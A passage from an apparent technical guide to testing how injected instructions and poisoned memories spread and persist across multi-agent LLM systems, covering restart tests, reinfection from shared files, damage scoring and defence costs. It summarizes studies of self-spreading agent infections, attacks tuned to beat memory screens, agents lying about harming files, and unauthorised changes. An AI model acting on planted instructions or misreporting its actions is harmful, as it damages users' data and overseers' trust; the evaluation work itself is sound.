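| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 15% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never stored the planted memory. But once the memory was in the store, it reached Sonnet about as often as it reached the other models, because a separate memory manager chose what each assistant saw. Sonnet acted on it 60% of the time.

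The gap between related and unrelated requests matters most in a restart test, because a tester who restarts an agent and asks it about something unrelated will usually see no sign of the planted memory and may conclude that the restart removed it.

The paper's introduction gives 60–89% as the share of planted memories that assistants retrieve, but in the results that figure is how often assistants act on memories they have already retrieved. Multiplying the rates for each stage gives only a rough estimate of the whole attack's success rate. The product is about 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, close to the 3% at the bottom of the researchers' end-to-end range for related requests, but 79% for GPT-5.4, well above the 66% at the top. The stages evidently affect one another, so a tester who wants the end-to-end rate should measure it directly.

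*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) follows planted content from an agent's memory to an outside effect, such as a message that discloses the state of someone's locks and cameras. It runs each of its 310 cases once on 24 configurations, which combine two harnesses, four memory systems and three models. On average, the content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases, agents recalled it in 76.1%, it influenced them in 53.7%, and it led to the outside effect in 50.3%. The largest drop came from agents that recalled the content but were not influenced by it. The later task in each case was on the same subject as the planted content, so these recall rates should be compared with those for related requests in *Hidden in Memory*. Agents would probably recall the content less often in everyday use.

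Storage can even strengthen an instruction by dropping its limits. In an illustrative example from Chen and colleagues, an attacker's document describes a payment procedure that is valid until 30 June. The agent's memory keeps the account details but drops the date, so on 13 July the agent pays an invoice into an obsolete account.

Both studies follow a single assistant, so neither can show whether a stored compromise spreads again. *Share-Borne AI Virus* does examine this. Across 1,473 infected agents, the planted goal and the spreading instruction almost always stayed in memory throughout the observation period of up to 15 time steps. But infected assistants often left the goal out of the documents they wrote, so checking memory alone would have overstated how often they passed it on.

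### A restart and clean-up test

1. Save everything at the end of the seeded run, including memories, instruction files, shared files and scheduled tasks. Start each later check from a copy, so that one check cannot influence another.
2. End every session and restart the agents with empty contexts. Before any agent reads a colleague's work, give it one task related to the marker and one unrelated task, then search its output and its stored files.
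3. Restart the agents again and repeat the check, at least twice in all.
4. Replace the seeded agent with a clean one. Clear every agent's memory and restore its original instruction files, but leave the shared files alone. Run the normal task and record which agents become infected.
5. Clear the shared files too and run the task once more. If the marker still returns, it is in a place that the tester has not listed.

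The order in step 2 matters because the seeded agent still has the marker. If other agents read its work before the check, a new infection will look like one that survived. Some systems also use a separate program that writes memories after the conversation, so a tester who searches the memory too soon may find nothing.

The share still infected after k restarts is the number of agents that still meet the criterion for infection, divided by the number that met it when the seeded run ended. In the invented six-agent test, the marker infected 30 agents over 20 runs. Of these, 18 were still infected after one restart (60%) and 15 after two (50%).

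Twelve agents lose the marker at the first restart and only three at the second, probably because most of the twelve had it only in their context, while most of the others had it in a file. A tester who stopped after one restart and assumed a steady 40% loss would expect about two infected agents after five restarts. If the loss instead stays at the 17% seen at the second restart, about nine would still be infected.

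An agent should not count as clean while its memory still holds the marker, even if it left the code out of its latest work. If only the latest work counted, an agent could seem to recover after one restart and appear compromised again after the next, though nobody had reinfected it.

The time to a clean state is the number of sessions after the seeded run until no agent meets the criterion and no store contains the marker. Both conditions must then hold for a watch period fixed in advance. A single remaining carrier keeps the system from being clean, so this time is usually longer than a typical agent's recovery time. In the invented test, 15 agents are still infected after two restarts, so the tester can only report "more than two sessions" for their runs. This result is censored, like the hop counts of chains that the test cut short.

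### Reinfection from shared files

After step 4 of the invented test, 6 of the 30 agents (20%) were infected again. Their memories were empty and the seeded agent was gone, so the marker most likely came from files left over from earlier sessions.

The 15 agents infected before memories were cleared and the 6 infected afterward are not directly comparable, because the 15 had kept the marker through two restarts, while the 6 caught it in a single session of new work. Those 6 can now write the marker into memory and into more files, so the tester should run the task for several more sessions to see whether the number grows. The tester should also count separately any agent that was clean in the original run and became infected only after the clean-up.

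*Share-Borne AI Virus* shows that a file can keep infecting agents long after it is written. In one 30-agent simulation on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an assistant wrote a document at step 5 that directly infected 14 others over the next 41 steps. Counting the infections those 14 passed on, the document accounts for 22 of the run's 30 infections. Wiping the assistant's memory at step 6 would have left the document in circulation.

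In another run on the same model, the first assistant to read a planted document did not take up the goal. Three others took it up after reading the same document later, and these three and the assistants infected after them made up 25 of the 28 infections. The chain that paused for 23 steps also resumed because users were still passing infected files around.

The researchers argue that resetting an assistant's memory does not end an outbreak, because the next infected file it reads can infect it again. They did not test this by resetting any memories, but the inference is still a good one. A reset assistant is much like one that has never read an infected file, and clean assistants usually took up the goal when they read one. The assistants reset in a clean-up would also have already proved susceptible.

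These long delays make the watch period hard to choose. Half of the infections from a document came within three steps of someone writing it, so a short watch would catch most reinfections but miss the document that was active for 41 steps. Suppose one infected file remains, a clean agent reads it in 10% of sessions, and the agent takes up the marker on 75% of those reads. The chance of reinfection is then 7.5% per session. A tester who watches for five sessions has a 68% chance of seeing no reinfection, and needs 39 sessions to bring that chance below 5%. It is much quicker to give every remaining shared file to a fresh agent and see whether the agent takes up the marker.

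### Removing the marker and keeping the rest

Clearing a memory also deletes everything useful in it, so the owner of a real system would rather remove only the poisoned entries. Chen and colleagues tested whether agents can do this. They started from a copy of the poisoned state and gave every agent the same neutral clean-up request, which did not mention the planted content. The agents removed or neutralised that content in 86.3% of cases. They kept all the legitimate memories that the case required in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. This standard is strict, because losing one required memory counts as a failure, but reporting only the removal rate would hide a good deal of damage.

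Repair rates also varied widely between configurations. With the memory system A-MEM, agents repaired their memories in 88–93% of cases on the OpenClaw harness but only 21–49% on the Hermes harness, depending on the model. The judge model disagreed with human annotators on 8–9% of labels and each case ran only once, so differences of a few points mean little. But with the same model, the two harnesses differed by at least 39 points, which is too large a gap for those errors to explain. A tester therefore can't rely on a repair rate measured on another harness, even for the same memory system.

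For the six-agent test, this suggests running step 4 twice, once with the tester wiping the memories and once with the agents repairing them on request. Comparing the repaired memories with those in the clean control shows what the repair destroyed.

### Stopping the source

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on a smart-home service in which stopping a misbehaving agent or rejecting its output came too late. A planning agent supplies a schedule for the devices once, at the start. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users' questions and switches a desk lamp, and a shared memory of the conversation carries what it has read from one request to the next. A separate automation agent controls two other devices and never reads the schedule.

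The researchers put a wrong entry in the schedule and raised an alert 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then the entry had typically affected 15 of the 81 tasks and caused 7 wrong lamp commands. The table shows what happened after the alert, averaged over five runs.

| Response to the alert | Further wrong lamp commands | Answers based on the wrong schedule | Commands from the unaffected automation |
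|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the planner's schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team | 0 | 0 (assistant stopped) | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| AIRLOCK, full quarantine | 0 | 0 (assistant halted) | 10 |
| AIRLOCK, selective cut | 0 | 33 | 10 |

Rejecting the schedule made no difference, because the assistant had already read it. The two cruder responses protected the lamp but stopped other work. Blocking every device command also stopped the automation agent, which had never touched the schedule, and stopping the planner's team shut down the assistant completely.

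AIRLOCK records what each agent reads and, after an alert, uses that record to trace everything the bad data has reached. It can then pause all the affected work or withdraw only certain permissions, in this case the assistant's permission to command devices. The automation kept running with either option, but neither repaired the assistant's memory. In all 55 runs with a late alert, the assistant gave no correct answers about the schedule, whatever the response.

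When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, rejecting the schedule prevented every wrong command and kept all 45 answers correct. The same clean-up can work completely or not at all, depending on when it starts. Testers should start the clean-up at several different delays after seeding and report the delay with each result.

The agents in these runs were scripted programs, so the table does not show how often a language model would act on the bad entry. But in a separate experiment with real lamps and language models, agents running Qwen 3.8 27B adopted a wrong calendar booking in all 80 runs that contained one. A late stop would probably work even less well against a self-spreading instruction, because it copies itself and a wrong booking does not.

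Zhan and colleagues also describe the clean-up that preceded the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. After the experiments were halted and the shared software repository was wiped, newly started agents replaced the agents' old message board within two days. The wipe may have missed something that reinfected them, but these agents had also trained while the old board existed, so it could have come back even if the wipe had removed every note. To tell which, a tester can run the cleaned system again with agents that were never exposed to the marker and have no access to anything left from the seeded run. If they behave the same way, the cause is in the agents or their set-up.

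### Results that depend on unscreened memory

OpenClaw, the harness used in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, does not check what the model decides to remember before adding it to the memory file. The near-perfect retention in memory and much of the spread that the study measured depend on this. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested its classifier only on memories saved from finished runs and did not repeat the simulations with the classifier switched on, so it is unknown how many infections the classifier would have prevented.

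The storage rates in *Hidden in Memory* also depend on the harness. For GPT-5.5, storage of action memories fell from 91.5% to 46.5% when a separate memory manager, rather than the assistant, decided what to keep. In another test, Pulipaka and colleagues gave the assistants a warning that an automated search had refined against attacks. The warning cut storage of planted preferences and beliefs to between 0% and 6.2% across the six models, but an attack tuned against it raised the rate for Kimi-K2.6 from 6.2% to 64.6%. A tester who adds a screen should therefore retune the marker against it before reporting the new rate.

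Screening has much less effect on the retrieval and use rates, because the researchers measured them on memories already in the store. Those rates would apply to any planted memory that got past a screen. The 84.2% storage rate in MemSecBench could also fall if the harness checked what it wrote, but the repair rates depend less on such checks because they were measured on memories that were already poisoned.

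A screen that looks for instructions would probably let AIRLOCK's wrong schedule entry through, because the entry is only a false statement of fact, the kind of content that the classifier in *Share-Borne AI Virus* mostly missed. In the invented test, a good screen should lower the counts of 18 and 15, since those agents carried the marker from one session to the next. It might lower the count of 6 less, because an agent can copy the marker from a shared file into its own work within one session, without writing to memory.

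## How much the final task is corrupted

Task corruption is the damage to the final result or to the outside world, compared with the clean control. It needs its own measurement because damage need not rise with the number of infected agents. For example, the 30 infections in the invented six-agent test don't measure whether the agents did the job correctly.

### Why spread and damage differ

*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) tests multi-agent systems by breaking one coordination rule at a time and checking the final answer. With one kind of fault, the answer was still correct in 43 of 72 cases, so checking only the answers would have missed 60% of these faults. Every run failed with three other kinds, which removed a required message, overrode the authoritative record or rejected the final action, because the system then had no way to reach the right answer. These were planted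 faults, not infections, but an infection probably also does little harm if other agents can make up for the affected step.

The damage also depends on what the infected agents are allowed to do. Sharma and colleagues describe a spreading command that uses one agent to take data from a database and another to send fraudulent emails. Its blast radius is two agents, the same as if it had infected two agents that could only draft text. They also describe a pair in which one agent checks the other's work. If the attack infects both, the checker can approve a harmful action that the other proposes. Infecting the checker may then matter more than several earlier infections combined.

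A run can be damaged even if its final answer is correct. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three aims for an attacker who controls one agent: to make the system return wrong answers, to increase its response time or running costs, and to learn what is in other agents' memories or configurations. The agent can achieve the second aim just by sleeping before it passes on its work. Testers should therefore compare the compromised run with the clean control on time, model calls and leaked data, as well as answers.

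### Comparing seeded runs with clean runs

In the invented test, suppose D produces the final result, a data file that another program reads, and E and F write summaries of it. The result is correct if the program accepts the file and the figures in it match a known solution. The marker's reference code is meaningless, but an extra line at the end of the file can make the program reject it.

The result is correct in 18 of 20 clean runs (90%) and 11 of 20 seeded runs (55%), so task corruption is 35 percentage points. About two of the nine wrong results in the seeded runs would probably have occurred without the marker.

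Hop 2 in this system is always D. Seven of the nine runs in which the marker reached D had a wrong result, compared with two of the other 11.

| Seeded runs | Wrong results | Wrong results expected at the clean rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Marker reached D (9 runs) | 7 | 0.9 |
| Marker did not reach D (11 runs) | 2 | 1.1 |

Nearly all the extra failures therefore come from the runs in which D picked up the marker. In the two infected runs with a correct result, D may have put the code in an accompanying message and left it out of the file. The five infections of E and F could not have affected the file, since neither agent writes to it.

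The comparison within the seeded runs is weaker evidence than the comparison with the clean runs, because the tester decided which runs to seed but not in which of them the compromise reached D. Perhaps B's work was muddled in some runs, which made D more likely both to obey a stray instruction and to get the figures wrong. To check, the tester can plant the marker directly in D's input in a new set of runs, or block the link from B to D and see whether the failures disappear.

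The 35 points also apply only to this marker. A real attacker would choose an instruction for the damage it does, and might prefer a file with one false figure that the program still accepts.

In a clean run, an agent can give a correct answer and still do something wrong. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, with no attacker present. The models made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, such as replying to the wrong email or commenting on an internal ticket when the user had only asked for a reply to a customer.

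The researchers also report an unauthorised change in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. By my arithmetic, about three-quarters of the runs with such a change came from 45 tasks where the request was ambiguous. The right response on those tasks was to ask a question, and any change counted as a violation. The tasks also had no goal for the agent to miss, so every run on them counted as having met it. On the other 156 tasks the figure is 4.1%, with a 95% interval of 2.2% to 6.4%.

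The share of runs with an unauthorised change ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. If a tester found such changes in 25% of seeded runs on comparable tasks, the marker could have caused most of them on Gemini and none on Qwen.

When a test covers several tasks, the tester should run each one with and without the attack, so that differences in difficulty aren't mistaken for effects of the attack. *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, uses this paired design, running every combination of model and task once without an attack and once under each attack that fits it. The two runs in a single pair can still differ by chance.

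### Ways to score the damage

The table lists five better ways to score a run than asking the agents what they did, which is the simplest method. It also explains why the agents' own account cannot replace these measures.

| Measure | What the tester checks | Problem with the agents' own account |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | the final answer against a known solution | an agent can report success and be wrong |
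| State comparison | files, databases and mailboxes before and after | agents may not mention, or notice, extra changes |
| Forbidden actions | a log that the agents cannot edit | an agent can refuse in words and act anyway |
| Data sensitivity | which confidential data an agent read or sent, and to whom | an agent may not know what is confidential |
| Recovery cost | the time and money needed to undo the damage | an agent can promise a repair that it cannot make |

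There is good evidence that agents' accounts of their own actions are unreliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed users' files. Of the operations involved, 44% were overwrites or other writes, 39% were deletions and 17% were leaks of secrets. The paper summarises the agents' reactions as "remain unaware, apologize, or lie", and concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a tool call has done to the files. An attacker can also tell an infected agent to give a false account.

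Correctness is easy to score when the task has a known solution, but a yes-or-no score is the same for a total that is off by one cent and one that is off by a million. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) therefore measures the size of the effect as well as the attack success rate, using relative error for attacks that mislead an analysis and a resource amplification ratio for attacks that waste computing resources.

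State comparison finds damage that doesn't appear in the answer. *Task Success Is Not Enough* gives each task a starting state, a goal and a list of the changes that the user has authorised. A program replays every successful change from the run's log, in order, on a copy of the starting state and checks whether the final state meets the goal. It then counts each of those changes as damage unless it was authorised or is one of a few bookkeeping changes. The program never reads the agent's closing message, so anyone with the log can reproduce the verdict.

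Replaying the log catches changes that the agent later reversed, such as a permission it granted and then withdrew, which comparing two snapshots would miss. But replay covers only actions that pass through the logged tools. Snapshots catch changes made by any route, if they cover enough of the system. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project the agent was working on, which a tester who compared only the project folder would have missed.

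Neither method detects a false figure in a report that the agent was allowed to write, because the change itself was authorised. They also miss an agent that reads a confidential file and quotes it in a permitted answer. Detecting these cases requires correctness checks and records of data access.

A log of forbidden actions is the clearest evidence that an agent acted on a malicious instruction. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026), which tests the programs that run coding agents, warns that an agent can refuse verbally while making a forbidden tool call, or claim to have finished when the files show otherwise. Its scoring rules are kept outside the agent's workspace, and Wu and colleagues likewise keep their log of forbidden actions where the agent cannot change it. Such a log contains only the actions that somebody thought to forbid, whereas comparing states against a list of authorised changes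 flags anything that is not on the list.

To score sensitivity, the data's owner should sort the data into classes before the first run. The tester can then plant a canary (a made-up secret unique to each run) in each class and track where it appears. HarnessSecurity-Bench checks whether the receiver obtained the canary. This is stronger evidence than the sender's log, because a sent message may not arrive.

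Recovery cost is the hardest of the five to score, and guesses about it are the most likely to be wrong. A tester can measure it by restoring a test copy of the system and timing the work. Restoring a deleted file from a backup may take two minutes, but nobody can recall an email that a customer has read. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, half of the runs with unauthorised changes included one that was visible outside the workspace. The benchmark records whether changes are visible there but doesn't rate how serious the consequences would be.

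Some results are prose, which no fixed check can grade. *INFUSE* scores runs with both fixed checks and a model judge. The judge is instructed to count an agent as compromised only if the injected text influences its actions or decisions, not if the agent just notices, quotes or reasons about the text.

### DamageFlow and the effect of weights

It is hard to rank two systems on five separate measures, so some researchers combine the measures into one score. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?*, a paper listed on the ICML site in 2026, describes DamageFlow, a benchmark that gives each agent a Blast Radius Score. The benchmark compares the state of a sandbox before and after a run, and scores unauthorised changes by the sensitivity of the resource, the impact of the action, how far the effects spread, and the cost of recovery. The attacks include malicious text in documents, poisoned tool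 descriptions, and instructions relayed from one agent to another.

In a pilot with 80 scenarios, two agents had the same attack success rate of 20%, but their Blast Radius Scores differed by a factor of 89. The attack success rate counts every successful attack equally, whether the agent drafts a misleading message or deletes a code repository.

The factor of 89 is much less informative than it looks. The abstract names the score's four components but not their weights or how they are combined, and both can greatly change the ratio. Suppose one agent's typical damage is three times as bad as another's on each component. The ratio is 3 if the score adds the components, but 3⁴, or 81, if it multiplies them.

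Weights matter just as much when rare events cause the damage. In an invented example, agents X and Y each fall for 16 of 80 attacks. X sends 16 misleading drafts, while Y sends 15 and deletes one customer database. Each draft scores 1 point, so the difference between their scores depends on the weight given to the deletion.

| Points for deleting the database | X's score | Y's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
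| 10 | 16 | 25 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 16 | 115 | 7.2 |
| 1,409 | 16 | 1,424 | 89 |

The two agents behave identically in all three rows. The whole gap comes from one event, so if Y happened not to delete the database in a repeat of the test, the ratio would fall to 1. The ratio would also be 89 if each of Y's 16 successes were 89 times as bad as a draft, and that difference would be far more reliable. Readers need the distribution of scores over the 80 scenarios to tell these two cases apart.

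Changing the weights can alter the ratio between two agents' scores without changing their ranking. If Y does at least as much damage as X on every component and more on one, Y scores worse under any positive weights, whether the components are added or multiplied. If X leaks more data and Y deletes more files, which agent looks safer depends on the weights. A tester who uses a weighted score should publish the separate components and recalculate the ranking with several sets of weights.

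Propagation is one of the four components of the Blast Radius Score, so testers who already report spread would count it twice if they added their infection count to the score.

*Data Agents Under Attack* also has a metric called Blast Radius, but defines it as the highest of five levels that any unauthorised effect reaches. This needs no weights, because testers only have to agree on the order of the levels. However, one leaked record and 50 leaked records at the same level get the same score, and one agent's level can't meaningfully be called 89 times another's. I would report the share of runs that reached each level, which at least shows whether a bad result was common or rare.

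### One faulty agent in differently shaped teams

The layout of a team affects how much damage a single bad agent can do. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six systems with two to five agents. The 2025 ICML version covers three layouts. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, all the agents talk to one another. In a hierarchical team, a top agent directs or judges others, who can also talk among themselves.

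They introduced errors in two ways. One method rewrites an agent's role description so that it does its normal job but makes hard-to-spot errors. The other intercepts the agent's messages and puts errors into them, by default in a fifth of each message's lines. The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging which of two texts was better, all scored from 0 to 100. The table averages the results over both methods and the two main models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

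| Layout | Score without a faulty agent | Score with one | Points lost | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 61.4 | 37.7 | 23.7 | 39% |
| Flat | 60.9 | 50.4 | 10.5 | 17% |
| Hierarchical | 60.4 | 54.9 | 5.5 | 9% |

The abstract gives the losses as percentages, but they are points on the 100-point scale. The conclusion gives the hierarchical losses as 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, but the paper's detailed scores give 6.7 and 4.3 points.

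In this study, no instruction spread from agent to agent, and the other agents worked normally on faulty input. A tester looking for infected agents would have found only the first, even though a linear team lost more than a third of its score.

But the layouts differ in more than shape. In the linear teams, the faulty agent wrote the solution. In one of the hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was one of two debaters, so a healthy agent attempted the same problem and a judge saw both attempts. Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer. A linear team with two independent solvers might be nearly as resilient, and a hierarchy without duplicated work might be much less so.

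A hierarchy is also more vulnerable to corruption at the top. In AgentVerse, the other hierarchical system, the researchers corrupted two agents at once and measured accuracy on the 50 arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy was 14% when they rewrote the role descriptions of the solver and the critic, and 2% when they rewrote those of the solver and the planner. When they put errors into the messages instead, accuracy was 14% for the solver and critic and 12% for the solver and planner. That is a difference of one puzzle, so only the role-description results are much evidence that the planner matters more than the critic.

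OpenAI released the two main models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, by 2024, and agents in current use are far more capable. The losses are not necessarily an upper limit for these newer agents, because the better of the two models did not always lose less. When the researchers rewrote the role description in linear teams, the loss was 17 points with GPT-3.5 and 37 with GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues explain that GPT-4o more faithfully followed the instruction to make subtle errors. A more capable model is therefore better at sabotage, though it may also be better at catching another agent's mistakes.

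Hierarchical teams also lost the least in checks on LLaMA-3.1-70B and o1-mini, but the ranking of the other team structures was less stable. When the messages contained errors, flat LLaMA teams lost 40 points and linear ones lost 35. I trust the individual figures less than the finding that a hierarchy with duplicated work limits the damage.

Errors sometimes improved the result. In one programming example, an obvious planted error led a second agent to ask for corrections, and the first agent then fixed an older mistake as well. One debating system improved by up to 12.1% at judging texts. Task corruption can therefore be negative, and a tester should report negative values rather than round them up to zero. A negative value may mean that the marker made the agents more careful, which a subtler attack would not do.

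### What a defence costs

Task corruption has a serious flaw as a way to compare defences. A system that refuses to do anything fails every clean and seeded run, so the difference between the two failure rates is zero and the defence looks perfect. Testers therefore have to run the clean control with and without the defence, and report whether the system is still useful.

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a malicious instruction intended to cause an explosion. The agents passed the instruction on over several hops, usually rewording it at each. They compared four defences. Two were general safety instructions. One told agents to be wary of suspicious messages, and the other also told them to warn colleagues. The other two were "vaccines", false memories of having safely handled a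 malicious message. In one the agent only refused, and in the other it also warned the other agents. The vaccines described a different kind of attack from the one in the test.

The researchers ran 36 simulations for each defence on each of five OpenAI models, all from 2024 or earlier. In a separate experiment, they gave agents harmless but unusual requests and recorded how often the agents complied.

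| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to be wary and warn others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Vaccine, refusal only | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Vaccine, refusal and warning | 90.0% | 87.6% |

In the middle column, the stronger vaccine beats the better instruction by only four simulations out of 180, which is little reason to prefer it. The difference is clear in the last column. On the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both instructions prevented every explosion, but the agents accepted only 26% and 17% of harmless requests, compared with 92% without the instructions.

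According to the abstract, the defences tend to reduce collaboration, but on average only the instructions did. The effects also varied by model. On GPT-3.5, the instructions made explosions more common, with 72% and 67% of simulations ending safely, compared with 86% without any defence.

How often agents accept odd requests is also a rough measure of how useful they are, and an owner might want them to question some of those requests. Peigné and colleagues used only six such requests and note that compliance may not track how well the team works together. They suggest measuring the outcome of the whole system instead. Their main experiment could not show that outcome, because it counted a simulation as safe whenever no explosion occurred, even if the agents had stopped sending messages.

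A defence can reduce the damage from a faulty agent without making the team's normal work worse. Huang and colleagues tested two additions to a programming team with a linear structure. One was an instruction to challenge colleagues' work, and the other was an extra agent that inspects and corrects every message. With both additions, the team's score with a faulty agent rose from 43.3 to 75.0 under one method and from 40.9 to 73.8 under the other. Its score without a faulty agent barely changed, at 76.8 compared with 76.2. These scores don't include the time and money spent on an agent that reads every message, so the defence may be expensive.

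DamageFlow includes a defence, BlastGuard, which applies least privilege to each user request, tracks untrusted text and checks each change before it takes effect. According to the abstract, BlastGuard reduced the damage in the pilot while "retaining 87.5% benign task utility". This could mean that the agents completed 87.5% of ordinary tasks with BlastGuard, in which case we would need their completion rate without it to calculate the loss of usefulness. It could also mean that they kept 87.5% of the usefulness they had without BlastGuard, a loss of 12.5%.

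In the invented test, suppose the owner adds a check on every message between agents. The share of correct results falls from 90% to 80% in clean runs and rises from 55% to 75% in seeded runs. Task corruption falls by 30 points, from 35 to 5, but 10 of those points come from the clean runs getting worse.

Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If attackers get a malicious instruction into a share q of all tasks, the overall share of correct results is 0.90 − 0.35q without the check and 0.80 − 0.05q with it. The check therefore increases the share of correct results only when q is above one-third, and few systems are likely to face that many attacks. But this calculation gives every wrong result equal weight. If one attack in a thousand ends in a fraudulent payment that costs more than all the failed tasks together, the owner should add the check anyway.

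## How many runs are needed when agents behave differently each time

In the invented six-agent test, the marker spread beyond agent A in 14 of 20 runs, and correct results fell from 18 of 20 clean runs to 11 of 20 seeded runs. If the tester repeated the test on the same system, these figures would probably change. Twenty runs are enough to answer some questions about this system but far too few for others.

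### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing at random among the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely token, but in practice agents still behave differently from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran six coding agents ten times each on 500 software problems, both at temperature 0 and at each model's recommended setting. For a given agent and setting, the share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs, and temperature 0 did not reduce the variation. They attribute the variation at temperature 0 to rounding errors, parallel computation and servers processing requests in batches.

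Small differences between runs can grow quickly. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the agent produced the same first 93 tokens, then searched one file in the first run and a whole directory in the second. The first run ended with a change in the wrong place, and the second solved the problem.

Temperature 0 can also change the behaviour the tester wants to measure. One of the agents solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended setting and 20.4% at temperature 0. Testers should therefore use the real system's setting and accept the variation.

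In a multi-agent system, the order of events varies too. If B reads A's file a second before A adds the marker, B is not exposed, and that timing may depend on how busy the model's provider is. Tool behavior also varies, since a web search can return different pages and a server can time out. Starting every run from the same saved state is still necessary, but the results can differ anyway. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office software tasks, resets its software before every run, and one model's scores on one task still ranged from 0.000 to 0.679.

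The model may also change during the test. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, made 584 runs in which coding agents tried to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They fixed the agents' versions and the models' names, but the companies hosting the models could still change the software behind those names without notice. They checked for such a change by comparing the average scores of the first and second halves of a batch of 156 runs, and the averages matched to four decimal places.

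A tester can make the same comparison and should also alternate seeded and clean runs. If all the clean runs took place on Monday and all the seeded runs on Thursday, the effects of a model update on Wednesday could be mistaken for task corruption.

### How spread magnifies early luck

In the invented test, if A happens to leave the marker out of its work, no other agent can pick it up and the run ends with no infections. If B picks it up, D, E and F are at risk. A chance event at the first hop therefore affects every later hop. In a simplified model by Sharma and colleagues, every compromised agent passes the compromise to d others, so up to dʰ agents are compromised at hop h. With d = 3, up to 27 agents are compromised at hop 3, and a single chance failure at hop 1 prevents nine of those compromises.

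As a result, runs differ more than they would if each agent caught the marker independently. In the invented test, the marker infected 30 of a possible 100 agents. If each agent had had an independent 30% chance of infection, about 17% of runs would have had no infections (0.7⁵), but 30% had none. The five runs that reached hop 3 account for at least half of all infections. Runs differ even more when a few agents infect most of the others.

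### The unit of repetition

The unit of repetition is a whole run, from the clean saved state to the end of the task. The invented test has 20 repetitions, even though it has 40 exposures, because exposures in the same run are not independent. If A garbles the marker, both B and C are likely to ignore it, and counting their responses separately would count one chance event twice.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike such observations are. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses it for repeated attempts at the same tasks, as the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks. For exposures, it is the share that comes from differences between runs. At 0, two exposures in the same run are no more alike than two in different runs, and at 1, all the exposures in a run have the same outcome. With m exposures per run, the variance of the measured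 rate is larger than it would be for independent exposures by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

In the invented test, the 40 exposures occurred in 16 of the runs, an average of m = 2.5 in each of those runs. If we assume an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 1.45, and the 40 exposures carry about as much information as 28 independent ones. The conversion rate is still 75%, but its 95% interval widens from 60–86% to 57–87%.

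The number of exposures differs from run to run, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes using the average number as a reasonable approximation. This approximation is probably less reliable for a spreading compromise, because a chain that succeeds early creates more exposures. The most infectious runs therefore count most towards the 75%. A tester can check the effect by comparing the 75% with the average of each run's conversion rate, which gives every run equal weight.

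Even a small ICC can matter when each cluster has many observations. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the records that an agent keeps for itself, made ten runs on each of 36 facts. The ICC was only 0.077, but the design effect was 1.69, which raised the number of runs needed for one comparison from 97 to 164 per group.

Adding exposures to the same runs helps less and less. For n tasks with m repeats each, *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives the effective number of observations as

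nm / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

As the number of files read per run (m) grows, the effective sample size approaches n/ICC, where n is the number of runs and ICC is the intraclass correlation. With 16 runs and an ICC of 0.3, the limit is about 53, however many files the agents read in each run. Adding runs is therefore more useful than making each run longer.

If the test covers several scenarios, runs of the same scenario will also resemble one another. *Share-Borne AI Virus* has 72 runs per model but only 36 workflows, so it calculates its intervals by resampling whole workflows, a method called the cluster bootstrap. This means drawing 36 workflows at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all. The result is then recalculated, and the process is repeated many times. The middle 95% of the recalculated results is the interval. *Self-Cleaning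 and Captured Anyway* relies on the cluster bootstrap rather than the design effect, which is only a rule of thumb, when the two give different results.

The invented test has one scenario, so the tester resamples the 20 runs. This gives an interval of roughly 1 to 2 around the average of 1.5 infected agents per run.

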